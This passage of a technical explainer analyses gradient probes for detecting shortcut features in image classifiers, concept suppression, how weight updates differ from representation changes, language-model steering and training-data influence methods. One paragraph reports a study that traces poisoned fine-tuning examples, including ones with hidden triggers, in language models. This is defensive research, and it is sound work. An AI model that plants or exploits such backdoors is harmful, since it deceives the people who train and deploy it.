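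$$a'=a+d\,(1-p_y)\,\Delta$$

and a false positive of $y$ to

$$a'=a-d\,p_y\,\Delta .$$

The picture affects only the length of the step, and not by much. Because the answers are wrong, $1-p_y$ in the first formula and $p_y$ in the second both lie between 0.5 and 1.

With $d=20{,}000$, each activation moves by at least 10,000 times the corresponding entry of $\Delta$. If a unit's two head weights differ by only 0.01, its activation still changes by at least 100. Activations at this point in a ResNet are usually of order 1, so the starting value hardly matters. For a false negative, units with a positive entry in $\Delta$ become very large, and the others drop below zero and are reset to zero. Apart from a small remainder, $a'$ is a multiple of the positive part of $\Delta$. Multiplying a representation by a positive number multiplies all its concept amounts by that number, so the same concepts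 stay active. Almost the same concepts are therefore active after the step for every false negative, whatever the picture shows.

Let $t^+_k$ be 1 if concept $k$ is active after the step for false negatives and 0 if it isn't, and let $t^-_k$ be the same for false positives. Let $q^{\text{FN}}_k$ and $q^{\text{FP}}_k$ be the shares of false negatives and false positives in which the concept was active before the step. Putting these into the definition gives

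$$S_k=\tfrac12\Big[(t^+_k-t^-_k)+(q^{\text{FP}}_k-q^{\text{FN}}_k)\Big].$$

The first difference depends only on the head's weights and the concept bank. The second is a count of how often the concept was active among the errors, and involves no gradient.

The second difference can't exceed 1, so a concept can pass the 0.55 threshold only if the gradient gives $t^+_k=1$ and $t^-_k=0$. The method then flags the concept if it was active in over 10 percentage points more of the false positives than of the false negatives.

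That is still a reasonable way to look for shortcuts. A concept is suspect if it supports "waterbird" in the head and appears more often in landbirds mistaken for waterbirds than in waterbirds mistaken for landbirds. But Vitry and colleagues use the gradient because they consider activity alone too noisy, and in this limit the gradient adds only one fixed yes-or-no answer per concept to the activity counts. An analyst could get nearly the same ranking with two extra decompositions per class, without running backpropagation on any pictures.

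The derivation would also explain why the score's reliability levelled off as $d$ grew. This part of the argument doesn't require a linear head or two classes. The method calculates the gradient once, at the original representation, so a longer step continues along the same line. As $d$ grows, $a'/d$ approaches the positive part of $-\nabla_a L$, and the set of active concepts eventually stops changing. The plateau would therefore appear even if the score were useless. The improvement before the plateau is better evidence that the score is useful, because the long-step score found colour better than the short-step score did.

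This may not fully apply to the actual experiments. Vitry and colleagues varied $d$ only on Colored MNIST, which has ten classes, so the direction of the probe also depends on which wrong classes have high probability. A 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 moves differently from one that it mistakes for a 5. The effective step may also be smaller than $d$. If the code averages the loss over a batch of 1,000 pictures, every gradient is 1,000 times smaller, and $d=20{,}000$ acts like $d=20$. With head weights that differ by 0.01, activations would then move by only 0.1 to 0.2, and the picture would matter after all. One could test this directly by computing the score from the formula above and comparing the two rankings.

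### When a defining feature looks like a shortcut

For a concept that is eligible, the long-step formula becomes

$$S_k=\tfrac12\Big[(1-q^{\text{FN}}_k)+q^{\text{FP}}_k\Big],$$

which is the average of two shares: false negatives that lack the concept and false positives that have it. The formula is the same for shortcuts and defining features. Any difference between them has to come from the errors themselves.

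The premise that false negatives have the defining features is true of the birds themselves, but not always of their representations. The waterbird in the reeds has a shape activation of 0, so the probe adds shape to it. The landbird with a waterbird-like shape, at $(2.5,\ 0)$, is a false positive, and a long enough probe removes shape from it. If all errors were like these two, shape would score 1 and background would score 0. A faint feature can cause the same problem as a hidden one, because non-negative least squares can set a small amount to exactly zero.

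When errors have mixed causes, the method flags the feature behind most of them. Suppose that 70% of the false negatives and 70% of the false positives are shortcut errors like those in the earlier table, and the rest come from hidden birds and lookalikes. Background then scores 0.7 and shape scores 0.3, so the method correctly flags background. If only 30% of each were shortcut errors, it would flag shape instead.

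On Waterbirds the proportions depend heavily on the audit set. The test split puts half of each kind of bird on each background. The unmodified networks classified 69.1% of the worst class and 45.9% of the worst group correctly. If the worst class is waterbirds and the worst group is waterbirds on land, accuracy for waterbirds on water must have been about 92.3%. In an audit set with the same even split, about 88% of the false negatives would be waterbirds on land, which is ideal for the method. If 95% of the waterbirds were on water, as in the training set, only about 27% of the false negatives would be waterbirds on land. Background could then score at most 0.64, even if every false positive had a water background.

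Vitry and colleagues say their Waterbirds audit set has the same correlation as the training set, so it is a little surprising that the method worked so well there. The validation pictures may have been more balanced than described, or the "open water" concept may be inactive in many pictures with water backgrounds. On Colored MNIST, they did find weaker results when the audit set shared the network's bias, because informative errors become rarer. An audit set where the shortcut never appears doesn't help either, because it contains no patches from which the factorisation could build the concept. They also say that the method works best with many errors, and that for a very accurate network an analyst may need stress tests or shifted data to produce them.

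As controls without a shortcut, Vitry and colleagues trained networks on digits with random colours. These networks reached 95.8% accuracy. At the 0.55 threshold, the method still flagged an average of 1.4 concepts per network with a biased audit set and 2.1 with an unbiased one. These concepts had practically no correlation with colour (0.027 and 0.038), so the paper's claim that the method did not invent a colour bias is correct. The errors of such a network should come mostly from badly written digits and lookalikes, so the flagged concepts could well be parts of digits. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have removed all of them, but it would also have missed some real shortcuts elsewhere.

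CelebA has a more worrying case. One of the common concepts flagged for "blond" has patches full of blond hair and the automatic labels "human hair", "hair", "body hair", "hair space" and "hair wig". Vitry and colleagues suggest that it captures the shape and length of the hair more than its colour, since many patches show long hair, and long hair is a plausible stand-in for gender. They acknowledge that colour and shape appear on the same patches. The ordinary reading is that this concept is blond hair, the defining feature of the class. It would score high if many false negatives have hair that is short, covered or badly lit, and many false positives have light brown hair. Checking whether the concept is active for short blond hair and for long dark hair could separate the two readings.

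Other CelebA concepts cover lips, eye make-up and foreheads. One uncommon concept for "not blond" is a dark background, which has a correlation of 0.318 with being male and is a much more convincing shortcut. Vitry and colleagues think patches of a single size are badly suited to an attribute like gender, which is spread over the whole face, and suggest using several sizes.

### Removing the flagged concepts

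If a concept is a shortcut, removing it should help the pictures that the shortcut hurts. Vitry and colleagues merge the banks of all classes, combining concepts whose cosine similarity is above 0.95. For each test picture, they subtract the flagged concepts from the representation and stretch the result back to its original length:

$$a_{\text{sup}}=a-\sum_{k\in B}u_k(a)\,w_k,\qquad \tilde a=a_{\text{sup}}\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|a_{\text{sup}}\|},$$

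where $B$ is the set of flagged concepts. The head then classifies $\tilde a$. No weights change.

In the bird classifier, removing background moves a clear waterbird on water from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, where its margin is exactly zero. Stretching the vector back to its original length gives $(2.24,\ 0)$ and a margin of 0.24, which keeps the label correct. A landbird on water at $(0.5,\ 1)$ moves to $(1.12,\ 0)$, and the classifier now labels it correctly. But stretching can also cause errors. It changes the margin of a landbird at $(1.2,\ 2)$ from $-0.8$ to $+0.33$, so the classifier labels it a waterbird, because stretching adds the length lost from the background component to the shape component.

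The waterbird on land doesn't change, since it has no water to remove. To improve predictions for such pictures, one has to remove evidence for "landbird", such as the vegetation concept. The bird classifier has no activation for vegetation, but the real networks do.

As a control, Vitry and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

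| | Unmodified | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST, biased audit set | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased audit set | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 15.0 ± 12.8 | 4.6 ± 7.0 |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with other colours | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 30.4 ± 7.1 | 19.1 ± 10.4 |
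| Control networks, biased audit set | 88.3 ± 1.3 | 82.4 ± 8.1 | 79.3 ± 10.4 |
| Control networks, unbiased audit set | 88.3 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 20.2 | 81.5 ± 5.8 |

The paper describes the ± figures as standard errors over ten runs, but at least one of them can't be. Ten accuracies between 0% and 100% that average 45.4% can have a standard error of at most 16.6 points, and the table reports 17.9. The figures are probably standard deviations. If so, the advantage over random removal on Waterbirds is 20.1 points with a standard error of about 3, which is very unlikely to be chance. On CelebA it is 8.4 points with a standard error of about 5.8, which could easily be chance. If the random results on CelebA were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the random removals would have beaten 53.8%.

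The Waterbirds result also fits a classifier that relies less on the background. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose by 17.9 points, by the same arithmetic as before, while accuracy for waterbirds on water fell only slightly, from about 92.3% to 91.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4%. Landbirds must have improved too, because waterbirds are well under half of the test pictures and their overall gain of 8.5 points can't account for the whole rise. Random removal also raised overall accuracy, to 84.8%, but did not improve accuracy for the worst group. These results are good evidence that the flagged concepts together contain much of the Waterbirds shortcut.

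A simpler possible explanation for the gain on CelebA is that removing evidence for "not blond" just makes the networks predict "blond" more often, for men and women alike. The published averages allow a rough check. Accuracy on the worst class, blond, rose from 81.3% to 86.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. Together with the group sizes above, these figures imply the following changes. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

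| Group | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 43.4% | 53.8% | +0.42 |
| Blond women | 84.1% | 88.8% | +0.41 |
| Not blond | 97.5% | 96.2% | −0.41 |

The three changes are nearly the same size. Lowering the classifier's threshold for "blond" could produce much the same table without removing any concept, so the rise in worst-group accuracy isn't evidence that the classifier relies less on gender. The similar changes don't show that this reliance stayed the same either, because log-odds are only a rough guide and the figures are averages over ten networks. The same problem weakens an argument in the paper's appendix. Vitry and colleagues say the suppression experiments indicate that a flagged concept containing only dark hair encodes bias. But they removed all the flagged concepts at once, and removing evidence of dark hair would by itself shift answers towards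 "blond" in this way.

On Colored MNIST, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy or left it about the same. The drop grew with the average number of flagged concepts: 0.8 points for 2.7 concepts, 8.2 points for 4.9 and 16.2 points for 5.7. The largest drop came with the unbiased audit set, which Vitry and colleagues did not expect because the scores had identified colour well there. Removing random concepts lowered accuracy even more each time, so the flagged concepts were less essential than average. Vitry and colleagues attribute the drops to concept vectors that mix colour with digit shape, so that removing colour also removes some of the shape. They list this as a general limit of the method and propose splitting such concepts further in earlier layers, as Fel and colleagues do. In the control networks, which had no colour shortcut to remove, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy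 by 5.9 and 12.8 points.

Even where suppression worked, the networks remained far from repaired. The 63.8% on Waterbirds is not much higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from a larger network with standard training. Vitry and colleagues quote figures of 86.7% to 92.9% for methods that use shortcut labels and retrain all or part of the network. They present suppression as something to try before deciding whether such retraining is worthwhile. For a shortcut like the Waterbirds background, a gallery of bamboo patches may be more useful for that decision than the 17.9-point gain.

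## How does changing a representation differ from changing the weights?

Training uses the same loss gradient as a gradient probe, but applies it to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the loss gradient at the unit the weight feeds into, times the activation the weight multiplies. A weight update therefore depends on both what the picture contains and what would have lowered the loss.

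### The weights of the head

In a linear head $o = Va + c$, the weight $V_{kj}$ carries activation $a_j$ into the score of class $k$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{kj}} = (p_k - [k=y])\,a_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_V L = (p - e_y)\,a^\top .$$

The gradient for the biases $c$ is the error vector, $p - e_y$. The representation gradient, $\nabla_a L = V^\top(p - e_y)$, multiplies this vector by the head's weights, while the head-weight gradient multiplies it by the picture's activations. A gradient probe therefore reflects which features the model relies on, whereas an update to the head reflects which features are present in the input.

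In the bird classifier, the landbird score is fixed at 0, so only the waterbird row $(1, 2)$ and its bias of $-2$ can change. Here are the gradients for four misclassified pictures, with shape first and background second.

| Picture | Activations | Representation gradient | Head-weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1.5, 0) | (−0.62, −1.24) | (−0.93, 0) |
| Waterbird in reeds | (0, 0.75) | (−0.62, −1.24) | (0, −0.47) |
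| Landbird on water | (0, 1.5) | (0.73, 1.46) | (0, 1.10) |
| Landbird with waterbird-like shape | (2.5, 0) | (0.62, 1.24) | (1.56, 0) |

A step goes against the gradient, so a negative gradient entry means an increase. For the waterbird on land, the probe mostly increases the background feature, which the picture lacks. The weight update increases the weight on shape and does not change the weight on background.

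For the landbird on water, the update lowers only the background weight and the probe lowers only the background activation. The probe can't lower the shape activation because it is already zero, and a ReLU's output can't be negative. The two calculations agree only because the bird classifier has no activation that supports "landbird". If it had one for vegetation, the probe would also raise that activation, while the update would leave the vegetation weight unchanged because the picture contains no vegetation.

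Weight updates do not necessarily favour the defining features. For the waterbird in the reeds, the update raises the weight on background, since water is all the classifier detects there. Even a clear waterbird on water, at $(2, 1)$, which the classifier already gets right, has a head-weight gradient of $(-0.24, -0.12)$, so its update also raises the background weight a little. A network can learn the shortcut through repeated updates like these on the many training waterbirds with water behind them.

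The two gradients are linked by an identity. If we multiply each head weight by its own gradient and add up over the classes, we get

$$\sum_k V_{kj}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{kj}} = a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j},$$

which is gradient times activation. Besides being zero for absent features, it is zero for any feature that the head gives no weight.

Changing the units affects the two kinds of step in opposite ways. Doubling the background scale, as before, makes a gradient probe move background a quarter as far in the original units. It makes the head's background weight move four times as far, because the weight's gradient doubles and converting back to the original units doubles the change again. So if the probe points to background and the weight gradient points to shape, an analyst should check whether the two activations have similar scales before reading much into the difference.

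### What one update does to other pictures

A probe changes one representation. A head update with learning rate $\eta$, computed from a picture with activations $a$, changes the scores of any other picture $a'$ by

$$\Delta o(a') = -\eta\,(a\cdot a' + 1)(p - e_y),$$

where the 1 comes from the biases. This is exact for any step size as long as only the head changes. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so neither can $a\cdot a'$, and every picture's scores move in the same direction.

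The table shows the bird classifier's margins after one step with $\eta = 0.5$. Each update starts from the original weights, and a positive margin means "waterbird".

| Picture | Before | After update on the waterbird on land | After update on the landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −0.50 | 0.51 | −0.87 |
| Waterbird in reeds | −0.50 | −0.19 | −1.28 |
| Clear waterbird on water | 2.00 | 3.24 | 1.09 |
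| Landbird on water | 1.00 | 1.31 | −0.19 |
| Landbird with waterbird-like shape | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0.13 |

Each update corrects the picture it came from and makes the other kind of shortcut error worse. The update from the waterbird on land also raises the margin of the landbird with a waterbird-like shape from 0.50 to 1.98. After that update, a bird on land needs a shape value of only 1.15 to count as a waterbird, whereas before it needed a value above 2.

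Using the two errors together works better. If we add their gradients and take one step, the weights on shape and background go from 1 and 2 to about 1.47 and 1.45. A second step brings them to 1.81 and 1.05, and the classifier then gets both pictures right. It now relies more on shape than on water, a change that no gradient probe can make. However, the waterbird in the reeds and the landbird with the misleading shape both end up further on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

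### The layer just before the head

Now leave the head alone and update the layer that produces the representation. Write $s = Uz + b$ for the numbers that enter the final ReLU, so that $a = \text{ReLU}(s)$ and $z$ holds the activations one layer earlier. The gradients are $\nabla_U L = (\nabla_s L)\,z^\top$ and $\nabla_b L = \nabla_s L$. After one update, the same picture has

$$s_{\text{new}} = (U - \eta\,\nabla_s L\,z^\top)z + b - \eta\,\nabla_s L = s - \eta\,(\|z\|^2 + 1)\,\nabla_s L .$$

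This is a gradient probe on $s$ with step size $d = \eta(\|z\|^2 + 1)$. The match is exact because $z$ depends only on earlier weights, which stay fixed. If $\|z\|^2 = 5$, a learning rate of $1/12$ moves $s$ as far as a probe with $d = 0.5$. A picture with larger activations gets a longer step from the same learning rate, even if its error is otherwise identical.

For this layer, then, changing the weights and changing the representation give the same direction for the picture in question. The difference lies in what happens to other pictures. A picture with earlier activations $z'$ moves by

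$$\Delta s(z') = -\eta\,(z\cdot z' + 1)\,\nabla_s L .$$

The update moves every picture along the same line, and it moves some further than the picture that caused it. If the misclassified bird has $z = (2, 1)$, its factor is 6, but a picture with $z' = (4, 2)$ has a factor of 11. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result for a linear layer without biases, where the factor is $z\cdot z'$.

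### Units that are switched off

The equivalence holds before the ReLU, but Vitry and colleagues place their probe after it, which completely changes the answer for features absent from a picture.

Suppose the waterbird on land has $s = (1.5,\ -0.3)$, so its background activation is 0. A probe after the ReLU still raises background, but the gradient before the ReLU is $(-0.622,\ 0)$. An update to $U$ and $b$ computed from this picture therefore raises only shape.

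No other infinitesimal change to the earlier weights could switch the background unit on either. The unit's input is negative and varies continuously with those weights, so under any small enough change it stays negative and the activation stays at exactly 0. In the probe, however, any positive $d$ switches the unit on.

A finite weight change computed from one picture can move a unit's input across the threshold on another. For the waterbird in the reeds, the background unit is on and has a gradient of $-1.245$. If $\eta = 1/12$ again and the factor $z\cdot z' + 1$ between the two pictures is 6, an update from the bird in the reeds raises the background input of the waterbird on land by 0.62, from $-0.3$ to 0.32. The margin of the waterbird on land becomes 0.14, and the classifier now labels it correctly because the background unit indicates water that isn't in the picture.

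Vitry and colleagues plot a Waterbirds network in which the probe systematically adds a sea-background concept to misclassified waterbirds. If the units behind that concept were off in those pictures, a small training step on them couldn't have switched the units on. The probe identifies evidence that would have changed the head's output, which can be quite different from what the network would learn from the mistake.

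### All the earlier weights

In practice, training updates every layer at once. Collect all the weights before the representation in one long vector $\theta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $a$ with respect to $\theta$, with one row per activation and one column per weight. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta L = J^\top \nabla_a L$, so an update of size $\eta$ moves the representation by

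$$\Delta a \approx -\eta\,JJ^\top \nabla_a L .$$

The probe in an earlier layer gave a formula of the same form, but there $J$ held derivatives with respect to activations. The result is now a first-order estimate, because all the layers change at once and their changes interact.

The matrix $JJ^\top$ measures how easily changes in the weights can move each activation. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one activation's squared sensitivities to all the weights. An off-diagonal entry is large if the weights that move one activation also move another. Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ lengthens the step in directions that the weights can easily produce and shortens it in the others, which turns the step away from the probe's direction.

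The turn can reverse a conclusion. Take a waterbird beside a puddle, at $(1.1,\ 0.2)$, so that both units are on. Its margin is again $-0.5$ and its gradient again $(-0.622,\ -1.245)$. If the weights can move shape more easily than background, we might have

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta a \approx \eta\begin{pmatrix}3.73\\ 1.87\end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe raises the background unit twice as much as the shape unit, and the weight update does the reverse. Both lower the loss. The update's predicted change in loss is $-\eta\|J^\top\nabla_a L\|^2$, which can't be positive, so the update is never more than 90 degrees from the probe. For the waterbird on land, the background unit is off, and the second row and column of $JJ^\top$ would be zero.

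We can see where the turn comes from by applying the result for a single layer to each layer in a fully connected network. Let layer $l$ compute $s_l = U_l z_{l-1} + b_l$, and let $M_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of $a$ with respect to $s_l$. Then

$$\Delta a \approx -\eta\sum_l (\|z_{l-1}\|^2 + 1)\,M_l M_l^\top\,\nabla_a L .$$

Each term is the effect on $a$ of a gradient probe at $s_l$. To first order, a weight update to the whole network therefore has the same effect on this one picture as separate probes at every layer, each applied before the nonlinear function with its own step size. The term for the last layer before the representation keeps the direction of the probe, except that it leaves out units that are off. Most of the change in direction comes from the terms for earlier layers. Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which use the same weights at many positions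 in the picture, and this sharing adds terms that link those positions.

For another picture $x'$, whose derivatives are $J'$, the change is $-\eta J'J^\top\nabla_a L$, which can point in almost any direction, including the opposite one. Ren and colleagues derive the same formula for a step on a whole batch of examples and split it into three factors. The first is the matrix $J'J^\top$, which they expect to change slowly during training. The second is the head's gradient, which sets the direction, and the third is $e_y - p$, which they call the energy. They also prove that the average distance the representations move is at most a constant times the average initial length of $e_y - p$, though they describe this bound as loose.

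Whether training changes the representation or only the head depends partly on the order in which one trains them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that training the head alone doesn't change the representation. If someone first trains the head until it fits the data almost perfectly, $e_y - p$ is close to zero, so later training barely moves the representation. When Ren and colleagues transferred a ResNet-50 from ImageNet to a smaller image dataset, they got the best validation accuracy by stopping the head's training early, rather than skipping it or running it to the end.

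Different parts of one update can also strengthen different features. For the waterbird beside the puddle, the head-weight gradient is $(-0.68,\ -0.12)$, so the head's update mostly raises the weight on shape. The earlier layers receive their gradient through the head's current weights of 1 and 2. Unless $JJ^\top$ changes this gradient's direction, their update mostly makes the network respond more strongly to water.

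### The equivalence in language models

Much of the recent work on this relationship concerns language models, where changing activations to influence what a model writes is called steering. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare steering with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which combines information from different words, and a small network called an MLP, and it adds the outputs of both to a running vector.

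In its simplest form, the MLP computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ from an input $h$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. Write $m = \phi(W_1h)$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of slopes of $\phi$ at $W_1h$. To first order, the output changes by

$$\text{steering:}\quad W_2 D\,W_1\Delta h, \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning:}\quad W_2 D\,(\Delta W_1)h + (\Delta W_2)m .$$

Adila and colleagues do the same for the gated MLPs of current models and find that the two expressions differ only by the last term. Changing the MLP's output can produce that term, but changing its input can't in general. The same problem arises with ReLU, where the slopes in $D$ limit any change made before the nonlinear function.

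Although the formulas look alike, they give the same values only if $\Delta h$ satisfies $W_1\Delta h = (\Delta W_1)h$. An MLP's hidden layer is usually wider than its input, so this system has more equations than unknowns and normally has no exact solution.

A change made after the MLP avoids this problem. For any single input, we can match fine-tuning exactly by adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. Adila and colleagues call this difference the oracle. It is harder to find one simple rule that gives roughly the right shift for all inputs. They place their rule after the whole block, because in a Llama model the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's. At every layer, they apply $h \to h + B\,\phi(Ah)$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices.

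They tested it on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, mostly of common-sense and mathematical reasoning. They report that average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. Individual results varied more, and one model was 3.1 points behind on a task with long nested lists.

This is good evidence that changes to activations can replace fine-tuning over a whole dataset. It is much weaker evidence about gradient probes, because $A$ and $B$ are themselves weights, trained on many examples and applied to every input. The rule therefore resembles an extra layer more than a step for a single error. A version with one fixed vector at each layer is closer to a plain shift in the representation, and it trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average. Two models can also have the same accuracy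 but make different mistakes. Adila and colleagues limit the theory to small changes and say that their experiments don't separate the effect of the location from that of steering at every layer.

Adila and colleagues also show that steering and fine-tuning can do different things. In a block that computes $x + W_2F(x)$, fine-tuning $W_2$ leaves the $x$ term unchanged, while steering after the block changes both terms together. Despite this difference, when they trained both at once, the resulting shifts were highly correlated. They attribute this to both updates multiplying the same remaining error by closely related inputs early in training.

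They then forced the two into perpendicular directions and compared the combination with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. Against a LoRA with slightly more parameters, the combination was better in five of nine comparisons, worse in three and tied in one. So the algebraic difference is real but brought only a modest gain in accuracy.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) turn a finished weight update into an activation shift. They multiply the update by a strength and differentiate a hidden layer's activations with respect to that strength, at zero. The derivative differs for every input, so they average it over a dataset to get a single vector.

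At the layer before the head, a weight update shifts each picture in proportion to $z\cdot z' + 1$. Averaging over pictures replaces $z'$ with its mean, so every picture gets the same shift, however closely it resembles the original error.

Kunda and colleagues trained models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and tested these styles alone and in combination. When they added the weight updates for the different styles together, vectors derived from the sum produced the requested style 42.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Applying the summed weight updates directly produced it 78.2% of the time. A merging method designed to make the first-order estimate more accurate raised the rate to 46.4% for the vectors and 79.9% for the weight updates. Part of the gap between the two must come from the setup, since the vectors acted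 at one layer and the weight updates at all of them, so we can't use this experiment to measure how much the averaging lowers the vectors' success rate.

### Comparing them as explanations of errors

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that changing representations and changing weights are both forms of adaptation. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They recommend changing the weights for global and persistent changes, and steering the representations for local or temporary ones. They base these judgements on selected earlier work rather than a systematic review, and call their ratings indicative.

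A gradient probe is more limited than the steering that Ostermann and colleagues discuss. Anyone can add a fixed steering vector to a new input, but computing a probe requires the input's true label. A probe can therefore explain a known error but can't correct errors on new, unlabeled inputs. Changing a representation and changing the weights can both have side effects. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering one attribute can affect others that the model represents in overlapping ways, and a weight update can affect other inputs, as in the bird classifier.

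No published study seems to compute both gradients for the same classifier errors and compare the features they identify. Arora and colleagues apply their attribution method to a language model's representations in one set of experiments and to its weight changes in another, but they don't compare the results. The correlation Adila and colleagues found is between shifts learned over a whole dataset and doesn't concern errors.

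Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing the two in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, although they aim to trace a language model's bad outputs to training examples. They mixed a small number of harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three models and tested how highly different methods ranked them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their representation-based method scored between 0.997 and 1.000, and the best method based on weight gradients scored between 0.591 and 0.728. For examples with a hidden trigger, the gap was wider on the Llama 2 and Qwen models, at 1.000 against about 0.1.

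These results don't show that the representation gradient is the better guide to an error. The method of Li and colleagues joins each example's representation and its gradient into one long vector and compares examples by the angle between their vectors. For a single layer, the similarity of two weight gradients is

$$(\nabla_s L\cdot\nabla_s L')\,(z\cdot z' + 1),$$

so it contains the same two ingredients, a comparison of gradients and a comparison of activations. The weight-gradient method multiplies them, while the method of Li and colleagues in effect adds them. Two examples with similar text and unrelated gradients get a product of zero, but they can still get a high sum. If the gradients are much smaller than the activations, as they often are, the sum hardly depends on the gradients at all. The near-perfect scores may then mostly reflect that harmful requests resemble other harmful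 requests.

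## What do weight gradients reveal about an error?

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, each computed from particular training pictures. An analyst can therefore compare an error's weight gradient with those of training pictures to estimate which pictures made the error better or worse. The analyst can also compare the error's gradient with a change in the weights to estimate which weights caused a new mistake.

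### Comparing two gradients

Suppose training takes one step on a picture $z$ with learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the loss on another picture $z'$ changes by

$$L(z',\theta_{\text{new}})-L(z',\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z')\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this into a method called TracIn, which adds up the effect over all the steps $t$ that used $z$:

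$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta_t).$$

Hardly anyone saves the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate.

For a linear head, the dot product has a simple form. Write $r$ for the error vector $p-e_y$, also called the residual. Since the head's gradient is $r\,a^\top$ for the weights and $r$ for the biases, we get

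$$\nabla L\cdot\nabla L'=(r\cdot r')\,(a\cdot a'+1).$$

A training picture gets a large score only if the model is wrong about both pictures in a related way and represents them similarly. If the model gets the training picture almost perfectly right, $r$ is close to zero, and so is the score.

Take the waterbird on land again, at $(1.5,\ 0)$. Only the waterbird score can change in the bird classifier, so the residual is a single number, $-0.622$. Compare two training pictures:

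- A waterbird on water at $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ has a residual of $-0.076$. The score is $(-0.622)(-0.076)(2.25+1)=+0.15$.
- A landbird on land at $(0,\ 0)$ has a residual of $0.119$. The score is $(-0.622)(0.119)(0+1)=-0.07$.

A training step on this picture lowers the loss on the waterbird on land if the score is positive and raises it if the score is negative. With $\eta=0.5$, a step on the first picture should lower the loss by 0.077, and a step on the second should raise it by 0.037. The actual changes are a decrease of 0.075 and an increase of 0.037.

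A positive score doesn't mean that the training picture taught the model anything good. The gradient step on the picture of a waterbird on water raises the weight on shape, which helps here, but raises the weight on background by just as much. The score doesn't reflect the increase in the background weight because the misclassified bird has no water behind it.

With two classes, the sign of a head score depends only on whether the two pictures have the same label, because the factor $a\cdot a'+1$ is always positive after a ReLU. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found the same problem with raw pixels when they trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The dot product made every training 7 look helpful for a test 7, although many were harmful.

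With more than two classes, training on one picture can reduce the loss on another with a different label. In the earlier example, the network classified a dog as a chicken, with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. If a training picture had the same probabilities but showed a cat, the product of the residuals would be $+0.22$. Both updates lower the chicken score, which outweighs their opposite effects on the cat and dog scores.

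The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. If we keep the activations fixed but set the head's weights to zero, as at the start of training, every residual has magnitude 0.5. The waterbird on water then scores $+0.81$ instead of $+0.15$. A score computed only from the final weights will understate the influence of pictures the model learned early, because their residuals are small by then.

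Large residuals cause the opposite problem. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that outliers with very large gradients get too much influence. One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, but in a two-class head this removes the size of the residual, so the score measures how similar the representations are, with a sign set by the label.

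### What the inverse Hessian adds

TracIn estimates the effect of individual steps during training. An influence function asks how the final weights would differ if one training picture had counted slightly more or less, with the model refitted to all the other pictures as well. Koh and Liang's formula, with the sign changed so that positive again means helpful, is

$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

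where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If $n$ is the number of training pictures, removing $z$ should raise the loss on $z'$ by about $I/n$.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training points' "resistance". When the model is refit, a single picture can move the weights much further in a direction that affects the answers to few training pictures than in one that would worsen the answers to many.

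To see how much this matters, we can give the bird classifier a training set of half waterbirds and half landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. We assume that pictures with the same bird type and background have the same activations. For this kind of model, $H$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the waterbird probability and $x=(\text{shape},\ \text{background},\ 1)$. The scores for the misclassified waterbird on land are as follows.

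| Training picture | Activations | Share of training set | Dot product | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.5, 1.5) | 47.5% | +0.15 | +0.57 |
| Landbird on land | (0, 0) | 47.5% | −0.07 | −0.60 |
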